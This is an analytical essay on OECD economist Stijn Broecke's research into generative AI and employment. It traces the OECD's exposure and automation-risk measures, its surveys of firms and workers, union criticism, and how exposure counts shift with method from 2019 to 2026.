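# Stijn Broecke on generative AI and the pace of labour-market change

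## Before ChatGPT: why the OECD expected no jobless future

Stijn Broecke is a senior economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and leads its research on the future of work. Broecke has a doctorate in economics from Royal Holloway, University of London, and previously worked for Mozambique's health ministry, the British civil service and the African Development Bank, according to IZA, a network of labour economists that Broecke joined as a research fellow in 2016. Broecke co-edited two editions of the *Employment Outlook*, the OECD's yearly report on jobs, on the future of work in 2019 and on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023.

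OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between those two editions. It made the public familiar with generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. Broecke later argued that AI could change work faster and more widely than earlier automation had, and that governments should act even though there was little evidence of job losses. The OECD's earlier position, which Broecke had helped write, was much calmer.

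### The 2019 Employment Outlook

Broecke edited the 2019 edition with Andrea Bassanini, and the two wrote the overview with a third economist, Paolo Falco (OECD, 2019, foreword). Their conclusion appears in the OECD's (2019) highlights: "Despite significant uncertainty, we are not heading for a jobless future anytime soon."

Falco gave the reasons in the second chapter, the OECD's *The future of work*. People have feared that machines would take their work since the Industrial Revolution, yet employment rates in most OECD countries had risen over several decades while computers and robots spread. When a machine does a job more cheaply, the worker who did it may well lose out. But the firm can also lower its prices, leaving customers with money to spend on other things that need workers too. New technology also creates new occupations. Four in ten of the new jobs between 2005 and 2016 were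 in industries that use digital technology intensively.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had calculated, from experts' judgements about whole occupations, that 47% of jobs in the United States could go to computers or algorithms within ten to twenty years. Falco preferred a lower estimate by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. They looked at the tasks in individual jobs, and Falco favoured this method because two people with the same job title may do quite different work. They found that 14% of jobs on average across the OECD were at high risk, meaning at least 70% likely to be automated, with a range from 6% in Norway to 34% in the Slovak Republic. Another 32% of jobs, with a likelihood between 50% and 70%, would probably change a great deal. The estimates cover only the jobs technology might destroy, not those it might add. Low wages or strict regulation can also delay the adoption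 of an available technology for years.

The OECD did not extend this reassurance to everyone. It reported that manufacturing employment had shrunk by 20% between 1995 and 2015, while the share of highly skilled jobs had grown by 25% over two decades and that of middle-skilled jobs had fallen. Low-skilled adults held the jobs at highest risk but were 40 percentage points less likely than high-skilled adults to take part in training. Employers had little reason to close that gap because they expected a better return from training people who already had skills. The OECD (2019) added in its executive summary that young people without tertiary education were worse off than a decade earlier in many countries, with more of them out of work, underemployed or on low pay. It therefore asked governments to improve adult training and extend social protection to people outside standard employment.

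AI played only a small part in all this. Falco wrote that further leaps in the technology might allow it to do many more tasks that only humans had been able to do, with effects that nobody could yet foresee. The 14% estimate was no help in predicting those effects because it was based on a 2012 survey of workers.

### Exposure and risk of automation

Over the next three years, economists at the OECD began to study AI in its own right, using two measures that are easy to confuse. *Exposure* is the overlap between what an occupation requires and what AI can do. It does not show whether AI will help or replace the worker. *Risk of automation* is an estimate of how far an occupation relies on skills and abilities that technology can already replicate.

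The exposure scores build on a measure by three US-based researchers, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. They used a record of AI's progress between 2010 and 2015 in applications such as image recognition. Online respondents judged how closely each application related to each human ability in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes almost 1,000 occupations. An occupation scores high if it depends on the abilities where AI had advanced most. Georgieff and Hyee (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, extended the measure to 23 OECD countries, using the OECD's survey of adult skills to let an occupation's score vary by country.

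The main source on automation risk is Lassébie and Quintini (2022), *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*. They asked AI experts how easily technology could replicate each of about 100 skills and abilities, then matched the answers to occupations through O*NET. Skills that the experts judged still hard to automate are called bottlenecks. An occupation with many bottleneck skills can therefore have a low risk even if AI can replicate a fair share of what it requires.

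Managers, for example, scored 0.85 in Georgieff and Hyee's average AI exposure scores, well above the overall average of 0.64, while building workers scored 0.51 and cleaners 0.25. Broecke reproduced these scores in an essay for the Capgemini Research Institute's *Nurturing the Future of Work* (2022). Suppose, for illustration, that managing requires ten skills of equal weight. Technology can replicate four of them, such as ordering and memorising information, and can partly replicate three more. It cannot replicate the remaining three, which are complex problem-solving, high-level management and social interaction. The first four skills raise managers' exposure because AI has progressed most in those abilities. But the risk of automation depends on all ten, and a firm that bought the software would still need somebody to do the work it could not.

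Accounting for bottlenecks to automation reverses the ranking of managers and construction workers. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter in the 2023 *Employment Outlook*, places management among the occupations least at risk and construction among those most at risk. This is partly because Lassébie and Quintini included robotics as well as AI, so manual work also counts as automatable. Law and ethics can also prevent AI from replacing workers in exposed jobs. The OECD noted that chief executives are among the most exposed, but that firms will probably always need a human at their head.

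### The 27% figure

The same chapter reports that the occupations at the highest risk of automation account for 27% of employment on average across the OECD countries studied, a figure newspapers repeated widely in 2023. To calculate it, the OECD ranked occupations by how automatable experts rated their required skills, took the group at the top, and added up the people who work in it. Those people are mostly in low- and middle-skilled jobs. The OECD named construction and extraction, farming, fishing and forestry, and to a lesser extent production and transport. The share was lowest in Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden, and highest in Hungary, the Slovak Republic and the Czech Republic. Lassébie and Quintini's paper gives 28% because it averages over a wider set of countries.

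The 27% figure counts everyone in a high-risk occupation and is not a forecast that 27% of jobs will vanish. Lassébie and Quintini found that even in the highest-risk occupations, only 18% to 27% of the required skills and abilities are highly automatable (the second 27% is a coincidence). They expected the work in these jobs to be reorganised and the workers to need retraining. The increase from 14% in 2019 to 27% in 2023 does not mean that the risk doubled, because the 2019 figure is the share of individual jobs above a 70% threshold.

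Some of the press applied the 27% figure to the wrong workers. In July 2023 The Irish Times carried a Financial Times story saying that the occupations at highest risk were "highly-skilled, white-collar jobs" in fields such as finance, medicine and law, and that they made up about 27% of employment. The reporter probably merged two passages from the OECD chapter. It opens with the fear that finance, medicine and law might suddenly be at risk, then tests that fear. The 27% comes later and covers mostly builders, farm workers and machine operators. Cayman Finance's *OECD warns of negative side effects of artificial intelligence*, published the same month, correctly reported that low- and middle-skilled jobs were most at risk and high-skilled occupations least, despite their greater exposure. The 27% is not evidence that the OECD expected generative AI to replace professionals, because it mostly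 concerns other workers and is based on experts' ratings from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### What happened to exposed jobs from 2012 to 2019

Exposure does not show whether AI helps or replaces workers, but researchers can check what happened to the exposed occupations. Georgieff and Hyee matched their scores to national labour force surveys for 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in nearly all the occupations they analysed, and they found no clear overall relationship between exposure and employment growth. In occupations where people use computers a great deal, however, greater exposure went with higher employment growth. They also found some weaker evidence that, where computer use was low, greater exposure went with slower growth in average working hours.

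People who are good with computers may use AI to become more productive and turn to the parts of the job that AI cannot do, but the study cannot establish this hopeful explanation. Heavy computer use goes together with education and income, and highly skilled employment had been growing for two decades for reasons that had little to do with AI. Very few firms were using the technology anyway (3.2% between 2016 and 2018, according to a US Census Bureau survey), so AI is unlikely to have caused much of the growth. Several studies had found a similar pattern, but the OECD conceded in 2023 that it was still unclear what explained the pattern and whether it was causal.

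The exposure scores in Georgieff and Hyee's study reflect what AI could do by 2015, and the employment data stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. At that time, most office workers had never asked a machine to draft a report, so the study's result cannot show what happens once they do.

### "Will it be different this time?"

Broecke drew this research together in the essay "AI and work: will it be different this time?" for the quarterly journal of Capgemini, a technology consultancy. The journal's readers are mainly business leaders. The essay dates from the end of 2022. Sogeti, a Capgemini subsidiary, presented the issue in *Nurturing the future of work* (2022), a notice dated 20 December, about three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Broecke very probably finished writing before that release, since he does not mention ChatGPT and cites as forthcoming a study by Lassébie and Quintini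 that came out in 2022 and two OECD papers on AI in the workplace that came out in 2023.

Broecke began from the 2019 Outlook and quoted its line about a jobless future, but omitted the opening words about significant uncertainty. In Broecke's account, the kind of work machines could do had changed since then. Earlier technologies had mostly taken over routine tasks from lower-skilled workers. AI had advanced in deductive reasoning, memorisation and ordering information, so business professionals, managers, engineers and lawyers were now the most exposed. Broecke therefore answered yes to the title's question with regard to who would be affected.

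In a section of his essay for the Capgemini Research Institute's journal headed "The robots are not taking over", Broecke argued that exposure to AI need not harm workers who have the skills to use it well. He first cited Georgieff and Hyee's finding of a positive link between AI exposure and employment in computer-heavy occupations. He left out their finding that there was no clear relationship overall, which makes the research look more encouraging than it was. He also argued that highly skilled people might be safe despite their exposure because much of what they do relies on bottleneck skills that "cannot yet be automated". But the experts had made that judgement in 2021, and such skills protect workers only until somebody builds a system that can automate them.

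Broecke then turned to what firms were doing. In the OECD's 2022 surveys of employers and workers, about two-thirds of companies said they met new skill needs through training, and fewer than one in five through attrition (not replacing people who leave or retire) or redundancies. In most of the manufacturing and finance firms that Anna Milanez, an OECD colleague, examined in case studies, AI had not changed the number of jobs in the areas it affected most. Where jobs did go, managers moved people to other work or waited for them to leave. One of her cases, which the OECD later described, was a Canadian car-parts maker that brought in AI software to cut custom metal moulds. Productivity rose sharply, and the firm reduced its workforce through planned retirements. Attrition spares people who already have jobs but does less for those looking for a first one, whom a survey of current staff would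 miss.

Broecke's recommendations followed from this view of gradual change inside firms. Broecke advised employers to train their workers and consult them before introducing AI, partly because workers in firms that did so reported better results. The only thing Broecke called urgent was for employers to deal with privacy, bias, transparency and accountability. A biased recruitment tool, for instance, harms the applicants it screens out and makes the firm miss good candidates. For governments, Broecke mentioned the proposed EU AI Act and New York's coming audits of AI tools for bias, and in the meantime pointed to the OECD's non-binding principles for trustworthy AI. Under these principles, AI should be safe, fair, transparent and respectful of rights, and someone should be accountable for it. Broecke did not suggest that AI might spread too quickly for training and retirements to absorb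 the change, and did not ask governments to prepare for job losses.

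## 2023: the case for acting before job losses appear

The OECD published its 2023 *Employment Outlook* on 11 July, just over seven months after ChatGPT's release. Broecke wrote the second chapter, which introduces five more on AI. Broecke argued that AI might soon spread through the whole economy, and that the lack of job losses so far offered little reassurance because losses could take time to appear. The chapter's final section is titled "The time to act is now".

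### Why AI might spread quickly

Broecke's *Artificial intelligence and the labour market* (2023) began with what AI could do. It presented two paragraphs about AI's effect on workers, then revealed that a person had written the first and ChatGPT the second. Broecke acknowledged that readers might have spotted the second because it was more formulaic. AI could also answer 80% of the literacy questions and two-thirds of the numeracy questions in the OECD's survey of adult skills, and experts expected it to answer all of them by 2026. By 2022 AI was beating people at Diplomacy, a game that requires negotiation and persuasion, whereas six years earlier the biggest AI story had been a victory at Go, a board game with clear rules. Broecke nevertheless repeated the OECD's 2021 list of bottleneck skills, those that are hard to automate, which included social interaction. The Diplomacy result suggests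 that the list was already becoming outdated.

Under 10% of firms were using AI, though about one in three large firms were. Broecke expected adoption to grow because the main obstacles were shrinking. More than half of the firms in an OECD survey had named cost as a barrier, but the cost of training an image classification system had fallen by 63.6% since 2018. A lack of skills was the second most common barrier, but the AI workforce had more than tripled between 2012 and 2019. AI is also a general-purpose technology, one that can affect an entire economy. Broecke concluded that it "may soon permeate workplaces, affecting all sectors and occupations".

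Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Developers pay to train an image classifier, but a firm that adopts one also has to prepare its data and reorganise its work. The tripling started from a low base. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, another chapter of the Outlook, Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen estimate that workers with AI skills made up at most 0.3% of employment on average across the OECD. Broecke's better evidence was that ChatGPT and similar tools were free or cost a small monthly fee, so office workers could try them before their employers had bought or built anything.

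Broecke's remaining premise, carried over from the Capgemini essay, was that AI can automate non-routine tasks, so automation might affect a wider range of jobs than before. In a note, Broecke mentioned animators who protested in February 2023 after a studio used generative AI for a film's backgrounds, and similar worries among voice actors, writers and lawyers.

The argument involves three speeds that are easy to confuse: how fast AI's abilities improve, how fast firms adopt it, and how fast employment responds. Broecke had direct evidence that abilities were improving quickly. Rapid adoption was a projection, based mostly on falling costs, and the evidence on employment pointed to a slow response. A language model may pass a law exam years before law firms trust it with contracts, and those firms may take longer still to hire fewer graduates. A government therefore cannot predict from improvements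 in AI's abilities whether or when jobs will be lost.

### What employers and workers reported in 2022

Much of what the Outlook reports about workplaces comes from the OECD AI surveys of 2022. Broecke wrote the main paper on them with Marguerita Lane and Morgan Williams. According to the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, the surveys covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance, in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Green and colleagues write that pollsters telephoned managers at companies with at least 20 employees and paid workers to fill in an online questionnaire. The surveys ran from mid-January to mid-February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released, so the answers mostly concern tools such as fraud detection and systems for running or maintaining production lines.

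Of the 743 firms that had adopted AI, 53% reported that it had no effect on their headcount, 25% reported a decrease and 20% an increase. The OECD notes that the gap between decreases and increases is not statistically significant. The survey covered only the direction of change, so the answers don't show how many jobs AI added or removed.

Workers were more uneasy about the future than these figures might suggest. The table combines results from Green and colleagues with those from Lane's *AI 관련 사용자 및 노동자 대상 OECD 조사의 주요 결과* (2023), a summary of the surveys for a Korean journal.

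| Workers' answers | Finance | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Know of someone at their workplace who lost a job because of AI (firms using AI) | 20% | 15% |
| Very or extremely worried about losing their own job to AI within ten years | 19% | 14% |
| Not worried about this at all | 46% | 50% |
| AI has increased their pace of work (AI users) | 75% | 77% |
| Expect AI to lower wages in their sector within ten years | 42% | 41% |
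| Expect AI to raise wages in their sector within ten years | 16% | 13% |

About 80% of surveyed workers who already worked with AI said it had improved their performance, and 63% said they enjoyed their work more, against 14% who enjoyed it less. But Broecke warned in a note to the chapter that the survey could not reach anyone who had lost a job at one of these firms or left because of the new system. Their absence may make the results on job quality look better than they should.

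BNN Bloomberg (2023) gave a more alarming figure, reporting that three in five workers worried about losing their jobs entirely in the next decade. This figure probably covers only AI users, who worried more than other workers, and counts even slight worry. It cannot describe everyone in the survey, since about half were not worried at all.

### Why losses might come later

Broecke gave two reasons why AI might not have reduced employment yet. Few firms had adopted it, and those that had might prefer to wait for people to quit or retire. Any harm could therefore "take time to materialise".

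The next chapter of the Outlook, subtitled "No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)", examines the evidence. Studies of the United States found no significant effect of AI exposure on total employment in the 2010s. In a large official survey of US businesses, 26% of firms using AI said it had led them to employ more people, and fewer than 10% said it had led them to employ fewer. Yet Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in a study of online job advertisements that firms more exposed to AI had cut vacancies for jobs that did not require AI skills. They thought too few firms were using AI for this to show in national figures.

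An example with invented numbers shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a country has 10 million workers, and firms using AI employ 3% of them, or 300,000. These firms need 10% fewer people and shed 30,000 jobs over three years, or 10,000 a year. If employment would otherwise have grown by 100,000 a year, it now grows by 90,000, and normal year-to-year variation would hide the difference. The change is much easier to see in the firms' hiring. If 8% of their staff leave each year, they would normally replace 24,000 people. Now they replace only 14,000, a drop of more than 40%.

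If firms using AI instead employed 40% of the workforce and behaved in exactly the same way, they would shed about 133,000 jobs a year, and national employment would fall. The example leaves out any jobs that AI creates, but it shows why a reassuring national total means little while adoption is low, and why the speed of adoption matters so much.

The survey is weak evidence for the claim that firms rely on people leaving, because it counted attrition and redundancies as a single answer. The OECD's case studies are better evidence. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Milanez, 2023), written under Broecke's supervision, drew on interviews at 90 firms. AI had reduced the number of jobs in the most affected occupation in 23% of the cases, and these firms split about evenly between moving workers and waiting for them to leave. In 20% of all cases, hiring had slowed or interviewees expected it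 to slow.

Several of the firms were open about this. A manager at a US bank, whose cash machines could now check a customer's identity by video, told the interviewers: "We wanted to slow down hiring and grow with the same number of people." The Canadian car-parts maker that relied on planned retirements went from 75 employees to 50 while its sales rose from $5 million to $20 million. At an Austrian bank, software took over the data entry and simple balance-sheet analysis that students used to do, and an entry-level job disappeared. These cases may understate dismissals because the researchers often found firms through their own contacts, and a company that had just laid off half a department had little reason to volunteer.

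Milanez also found firms that kept staff because they did not yet trust the software. An Austrian insurer wanted people who could still index documents by hand if the system failed, and expected to need them less the longer it ran without trouble. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, Lane said firms had told the OECD that AI mostly automated tasks instead of whole jobs, and that it "just isn't quite there yet". These limitations protect workers only until the technology improves. A manager at a French energy company expected "the revolution on the workers' side" in four or five years.

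According to the OECD's chapter, new technology can also take years to raise productivity, and may lower it at first, because firms begin by spending money on specialists and on reorganising the work. During that period, AI could even increase employment at firms that would later cut jobs.

### What Broecke wanted governments to do

In the chapter, Broecke saw an "urgent need for policy action", mainly to make AI trustworthy in the sense of the OECD's principles, and counted workers' right to organise among the rights AI must respect. Broecke did not predict mass unemployment, and treated job loss as calling for a milder response. In March 2023, Lane, Williams and Broecke had described it in the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* as "an issue that should be closely monitored".

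There was good reason to treat the two differently, because a biased recruitment system can do harm from the day a firm switches it on, whatever happens to employment. It can repeat the same mistake in thousands of decisions, while a prejudiced manager can turn away only the applicants that manager sees. Many workers shared the concern. Lane reports that 57% wanted a ban on AI deciding whom to dismiss, and 40% wanted a ban on it deciding whom to hire.

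Broecke's first tool was law. Rules on data protection, discrimination and consumer protection already covered part of the problem, but governments had to keep them up to date. Some were also considering AI-specific laws, such as the EU's AI Act. Broecke wrote that guidelines are quicker to change, but that legislation is easier to enforce and would need the backing of regulators or independent auditors. Broecke also thought that clear rules would encourage firms to adopt AI because they would know what the law required. However, faster adoption would also bring forward any job losses.

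Broecke also saw a role for social dialogue, meaning consultation and bargaining between employers and workers' representatives. European employers and unions in insurance and telecommunications had signed agreements on the transparent use of data and on protection against bias, but there were few such agreements. Union membership had fallen in many countries, and negotiators on both sides often knew little about AI. Training was the other main tool. Broecke wanted public policy to encourage employers to train their staff, and also to use schools and universities, where much of the training for AI takes place.

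Broecke's list does not include unemployment benefits or other income support for people whose jobs disappear, although the 2019 Outlook had called for wider social protection. In its chapter on jobs, the OECD goes somewhat further and recommends that governments review taxes that favour machines over workers, because these can make it profitable to replace someone with software that is hardly any better. It also recommends strengthening competition policy, so that firms pass their savings on to customers, and preparing for possible disruption from large language models.

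Broecke admitted that the evidence was thin and that researchers were "constantly running after the facts", but justified acting anyway by rejecting technological determinism, the belief that technology alone determines the outcome. If policy can influence how firms use AI, waiting for conclusive evidence means letting other people decide first.

### The trade unions' response

The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, replied on the day of publication. TUAC (2023) welcomed the call for regulation and collective bargaining but objected to an "overly optimistic tone" that weakened the case for urgent action. The surveys had reached only workers who still had their jobs after AI arrived and who had internet access. The studies of total employment used data several years old. TUAC also thought the OECD should have said more plainly that attrition can make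 employment stagnate or fall without anyone being dismissed, if firms do not replace people who retire.

The criticism of the worker survey is fair, and Broecke and the OECD had already acknowledged most of it. It does not apply to the headcount figures, which came from employers, but employers have their own reasons to be discreet. A manager at an Austrian manufacturer told Milanez's interviewers that, thanks to AI, the company no longer had to hire in line with its sales, but that "officially, such a thing must not be mentioned."

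TUAC raised another possible change that would not show up in a headcount. One British study had found higher staff turnover at firms that adopted AI, but no clear change in the number employed. The turnover might be a one-off replacement of old skills with new ones, or it might mean that firms can fill a job with less qualified people on temporary contracts once AI can do the difficult parts. The study could not show which explanation was correct.

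As a union body, TUAC proposed stronger unions and collective bargaining. It argued that bargaining would also support employment, since workers who receive a share of the gains spend it on things that other people produce. But this would reach few workers. By the figures TUAC quotes, collective agreements covered 32.1% of workers in OECD countries in 2020, and only 15.8% belonged to a union.

### The message in Broecke's talks

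Broecke took much the same message to other audiences. In June, shortly before the Outlook came out, Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment lawyers, released the podcast *Stijn Broecke on AI and the labour market* (2023). The alliance's summary mentions the structural changes that "a rapid wave of AI-driven automation may bring" and presents dialogue and investment in skills as ways to smooth the transition.

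In November 2023 Broecke spoke online to SAI, a Belgian computing association. *De impact van AI op de arbeidsmarkt* (Broecke, 2023), the slides for the talk, put little emphasis on speed. In one heading he wrote that AI had so far had little effect on company staff numbers. In another he wrote that action was under way but more was needed, and the points below it include international cooperation on generative AI.

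Broecke added a reason for the missing job losses at a conference in San José, Costa Rica, in May 2024. *The impact of AI on the Labour Market* (Broecke, 2024), the slides for the talk, lists labour shortages, along with low adoption and attrition, in answer to the question "Why is the employment effect of AI small (so far…)?" Broecke wrote that firms facing shortages had "typically" moved workers to other jobs. If so, this protection would weaken whenever staff became easier to find. But there is little evidence that such moves were typical. Milanez traced redeployment to labour shortages in only two case studies, one of them a Canadian maker of stone countertops whose owner found it hard to recruit.

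The slides from San José also used the headcount figures from early 2022, although generative AI had been in public use for a year and a half by the time of the presentation. The words "so far" therefore described the effects of an older kind of AI.

### What would count against the argument

Broecke warned that job losses would come later but set no date for them, so their absence today cannot disprove the warning. Parts of the argument could still turn out to be wrong. Broecke would have misjudged adoption if AI tools stayed cheap for years and most firms still did not use them. If most firms did adopt them, low adoption could no longer explain why jobs had survived.

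Attrition cannot explain it for long either. In the invented country above, 8% of staff leave each year, so a firm that wants to shrink by 10% can do so in under two years without dismissing anybody. If firms that had used AI heavily for five years were still hiring as many people for exposed jobs as similar firms without it, that would be strong evidence against the expected losses. A fall in hiring would appear well before a fall in national employment, but it would also need to be compared with hiring at similar firms without AI, because a weak economy reduces hiring too.

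A rival explanation is that AI may create about as much work as it removes. The OECD calls the overall effect theoretically ambiguous because of the lower prices and new occupations that Falco described in 2019. Both this explanation and Broecke's predict that total employment will hardly change while adoption is low, and their predictions diverge only as adoption rises. The US firms' reports that AI had led them to employ more people support the rival explanation, though growing companies may simply be more likely to buy new technology.

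Most of Broecke's proposals would be worth adopting even if AI never reduced employment. Workers unfairly rejected by an algorithm need a way to challenge the decision even in a booming economy, and people whose tasks change need training even if they keep their jobs. The case is weaker for large programmes that retrain people for new occupations. If few jobs disappeared, governments would be paying for unnecessary career changes, and they would have to guess which skills AI will not replicate next.

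## 2024 to 2026: which workers are exposed to generative AI

The exposure scores and surveys that Broecke relied on in 2023 described AI from before ChatGPT. In November 2024 the OECD published estimates of exposure to generative AI in a report on regional labour markets, *Job Creation and Local Economic Development 2024*. Agustin Basauri was lead author of the chapter on AI. Broecke neither wrote nor supervised the report, but its acknowledgements thank him and eight other people for comments and inputs.

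### How the OECD counted exposed workers

The OECD chapter *Beyond automation* (2024) builds on *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They went through the tasks that O*NET, the US database of occupations, lists for each job. They counted a task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality.

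The OECD used two versions of this count. "Exposure now" includes only tasks that a chatbot like the early ChatGPT could speed up by itself. "Exposure now or in the near future" adds tasks that would need extra software built around the model, for instance to connect it to a company's records, but does not assume any major advance in the models. Under the OECD's own thresholds, an occupation is exposed if more than 20% of its tasks qualify and highly exposed if more than 50% do.

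Insurance underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, are among the chapter's examples of a highly exposed occupation once the extra software is counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an underwriter has ten tasks. A chatbot alone could halve the time for three of them, such as drafting a letter that explains a refusal. Software connected to the insurer's files could do the same for four more, such as summarising an applicant's past claims. The other three, such as negotiating with a broker, take as long as before. Exposure is then 30% now and 70% in the near future, so the occupation moves from exposed to highly exposed. Every underwriter in a region counts as highly exposed, regardless of which tasks that person actually does.

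By this method, about 26% of workers across the OECD were exposed in 2024, but only 1% were highly exposed. With the extra software, the shares rise to 70% and 39%.

On average, 32% of workers in urban areas were exposed to generative AI, compared with 21% elsewhere, mainly because of the industries found in cities. In the European Union, 71% of workers in information and communications were exposed, compared with 5% in agriculture. Of all regions, Greater London has the highest share of workers who could soon be highly exposed to generative AI, at 77%, and the lowest share in jobs at high risk from earlier automation, at less than 1%.

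Highly educated workers were more than twice as exposed as the least educated, whereas earlier automation put less educated workers at greater risk. Women were also somewhat more exposed than men. The share of women's tasks that AI could speed up was 4 percentage points higher, and the OECD expected this gap to reach 6 points. Education, health and social work employ over 30% of working women but only about 9% of men. Many more men than women work in construction and manufacturing, where exposure is low.

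The OECD presents these results as a reversal of earlier automation, but part of the reversal comes from a change of measure, since the older figures are for risk of automation and the new ones are for where AI could save time. Managers already ranked far above cleaners in Georgieff and Hyee's exposure scores, which predate ChatGPT. The choice of cut-off also affects the figures. The regional report puts 12% of workers at high risk of automation, compared with 27% in the 2023 *Employment Outlook*, although both figures come from the same expert ratings.

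The chapter also tries to separate jobs that AI might assist from jobs it might replace. It uses a method from Carlo Pizzinelli's work for the International Monetary Fund, which treats a job as easier to assist if it involves factors such as personal responsibility or face-to-face contact. Over 70% of occupations in management and in education are classed as highly exposed and hard to assist, and therefore more open to displacement. This is odd, because the 2023 Outlook had placed managers among the workers least at risk, and the chapter reports that jobs requiring more education are usually easier to assist. The OECD concedes that the method cannot determine which occupations will lose jobs.

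### What small firms reported

Broecke had a larger role in the OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* (2025), which his OECD colleagues Lane and Ruggiu wrote under his and Glenda Quintini's supervision. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in seven countries in late 2024. It interviewed the person with the best overview of each firm's technology, often the owner or manager.

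Thirty-one percent of the firms used generative AI. Angelica Salvi del Pero, another OECD economist, gave the national figures in slides for a conference in Athens in March 2026: 23.5% in Japan, 25.2% in Korea, 27.7% in the United Kingdom, 32.7% in Canada, 33.0% in Ireland, 34.1% in Austria and 38.7% in Germany. A firm counted as a user if just one person there used ChatGPT, so these figures are generous. Firms mostly used the tools for simple, one-off tasks outside their core business.

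Among the firms using generative AI, 83% told the OECD that it had not changed how many staff they needed, 9% said they needed fewer and 6% said they needed more. About a third said it had reduced the workload. Of the firms using it that had experienced a skill gap, 39% said it had helped to compensate for the gap. One in five firms using generative AI said it had increased their need for highly skilled workers relative to less skilled ones, about twice as many as said the opposite.

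The OECD suggests that firms would rather wait before changing their staffing, which is close to what Broecke argued in 2023. The survey is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that occasional help with marketing copy does not replace anybody. It also found that 14% of users relied less on outside contractors. This is a sign of displacement that a headcount would miss, because contractors such as freelance designers are not on the client's staff.

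Salvi del Pero put the staffing figures on a slide headed "So far, AI had a positive impact on jobs". The figures do not support that heading, because slightly more firms said they needed fewer staff than said they needed more. The positive results on the slide are about performance and health and safety, and come from the OECD's 2022 survey of manufacturing and finance.

The survey supports Broecke's expectation that cheaper tools would bring AI to more firms, since earlier AI had been largely confined to big companies. Official figures also support it. According to ITIF (2026), a US think tank, over 20% of firms in OECD countries used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% a year earlier. This increase is better evidence of fast adoption than the falling training costs Broecke cited.

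### The 2026 capability gap index

In 2026 the Canadian trade magazine Wealth Professional reported that clerical and administrative workers faced a risk of displacement "now". Its article, *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, covered a new index of about 900 occupations. The OECD is more careful in the original paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), which describes potential exposure and adds that the actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and the choices of firms and societies.

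The paper has no named authors, and Broecke has no stated role in it. It uses indicators developed by an OECD team that studies AI's implications for education. Stuart Elliott manages the team, and Broecke is not among the staff listed on the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page.

The index compares what each occupation requires with what current AI can do in nine areas. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists them: language; social interaction; problem-solving; creativity; critical thinking and awareness of one's own thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; handling objects; and robotic intelligence. The OECD rates AI from one to five in each area, with five meaning fully equivalent to a human, and placed current systems at level two or three. If a job requires level four in social interaction and AI has reached level two,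 the gap in that area is two levels. Occupations with smaller overall gaps are more exposed.

Office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8. Production follows at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5, and sales at 2.6. Legal and educational occupations are both at 5.8, and community and social services have the largest gap, at 6.4. Clerical work ranks as most exposed because it consists largely of processing information by fixed rules. A data entry clerk rarely has to calm an angry client, work in an unpredictable place or take responsibility for a difficult decision, so AI falls short in few areas.

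Under the 2024 method, which counts tasks, a lawyer becomes more exposed if a chatbot halves the time needed to draft contracts. In the 2026 capability index, lawyers remain among the least exposed, because AI still lacks the judgement and social understanding that the rest of the job requires. The index is closer in this respect to the OECD's older measure of automation risk, in which professionals were protected by bottleneck skills, meaning skills that are hard to automate. It also puts factory and kitchen workers back near the top of the ranking. The 2024 report is therefore more useful for identifying whose work may change, while the 2026 index is more useful for identifying jobs that AI could come close to covering completely.

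The index may already be out of date, because the OECD finalised its indicators' ratings of AI in November 2024. Wealth Professional reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. Since 2024, AI systems have become able to carry out multi-step tasks in browsers and office software, so they may have made part of that rise already.

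### How much the count depends on the method

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the reliability of the 2023 framework that the OECD had used. They had seven AI models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, and compared the results with ratings that GPT-4 had produced for Eloundou's team.

The estimated number of exposed workers depends heavily on the score given to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. A task that a chatbot can speed up by itself scores 1, and a task that AI cannot speed up scores 0. A task that needs extra software, or the ability to interpret images, can score 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations with an average score above 0.5.

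| Credit for tasks needing extra software or vision | GPT-4 ratings of 2023 | New ratings by seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

With the 2023 ratings, the number of exposed workers rises more than thirteenfold when the extra software is fully counted, even though the assessment of what AI can do stays the same. The OECD's "now" count excludes this software and its "near future" count fully includes it, which is why the share of highly exposed workers rises from 1% to 39%. The OECD was right to publish both counts, but a newspaper that quotes only one leaves out most of the uncertainty.

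The estimate also depends on the instructions given to the raters. With half credit, the seven models' ratings put 69.0 million workers above the line when the prompt contained little more than a description of the job and task. The number fell to 39.0 million when Mouchel and colleagues added news and research about AI, described the working conditions and made the models break each task into steps. Neither figure is confirmed, because no human panel validated the new ratings and the models were much smaller than the best available.

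The two sets of ratings agreed more closely on which workers are exposed than on how many. In both, the best-paid fifth of workers were far more exposed than the worst-paid fifth. The OECD's finding that generative AI mostly affects educated office workers is therefore much more reliable than its estimate of how many workers are affected.

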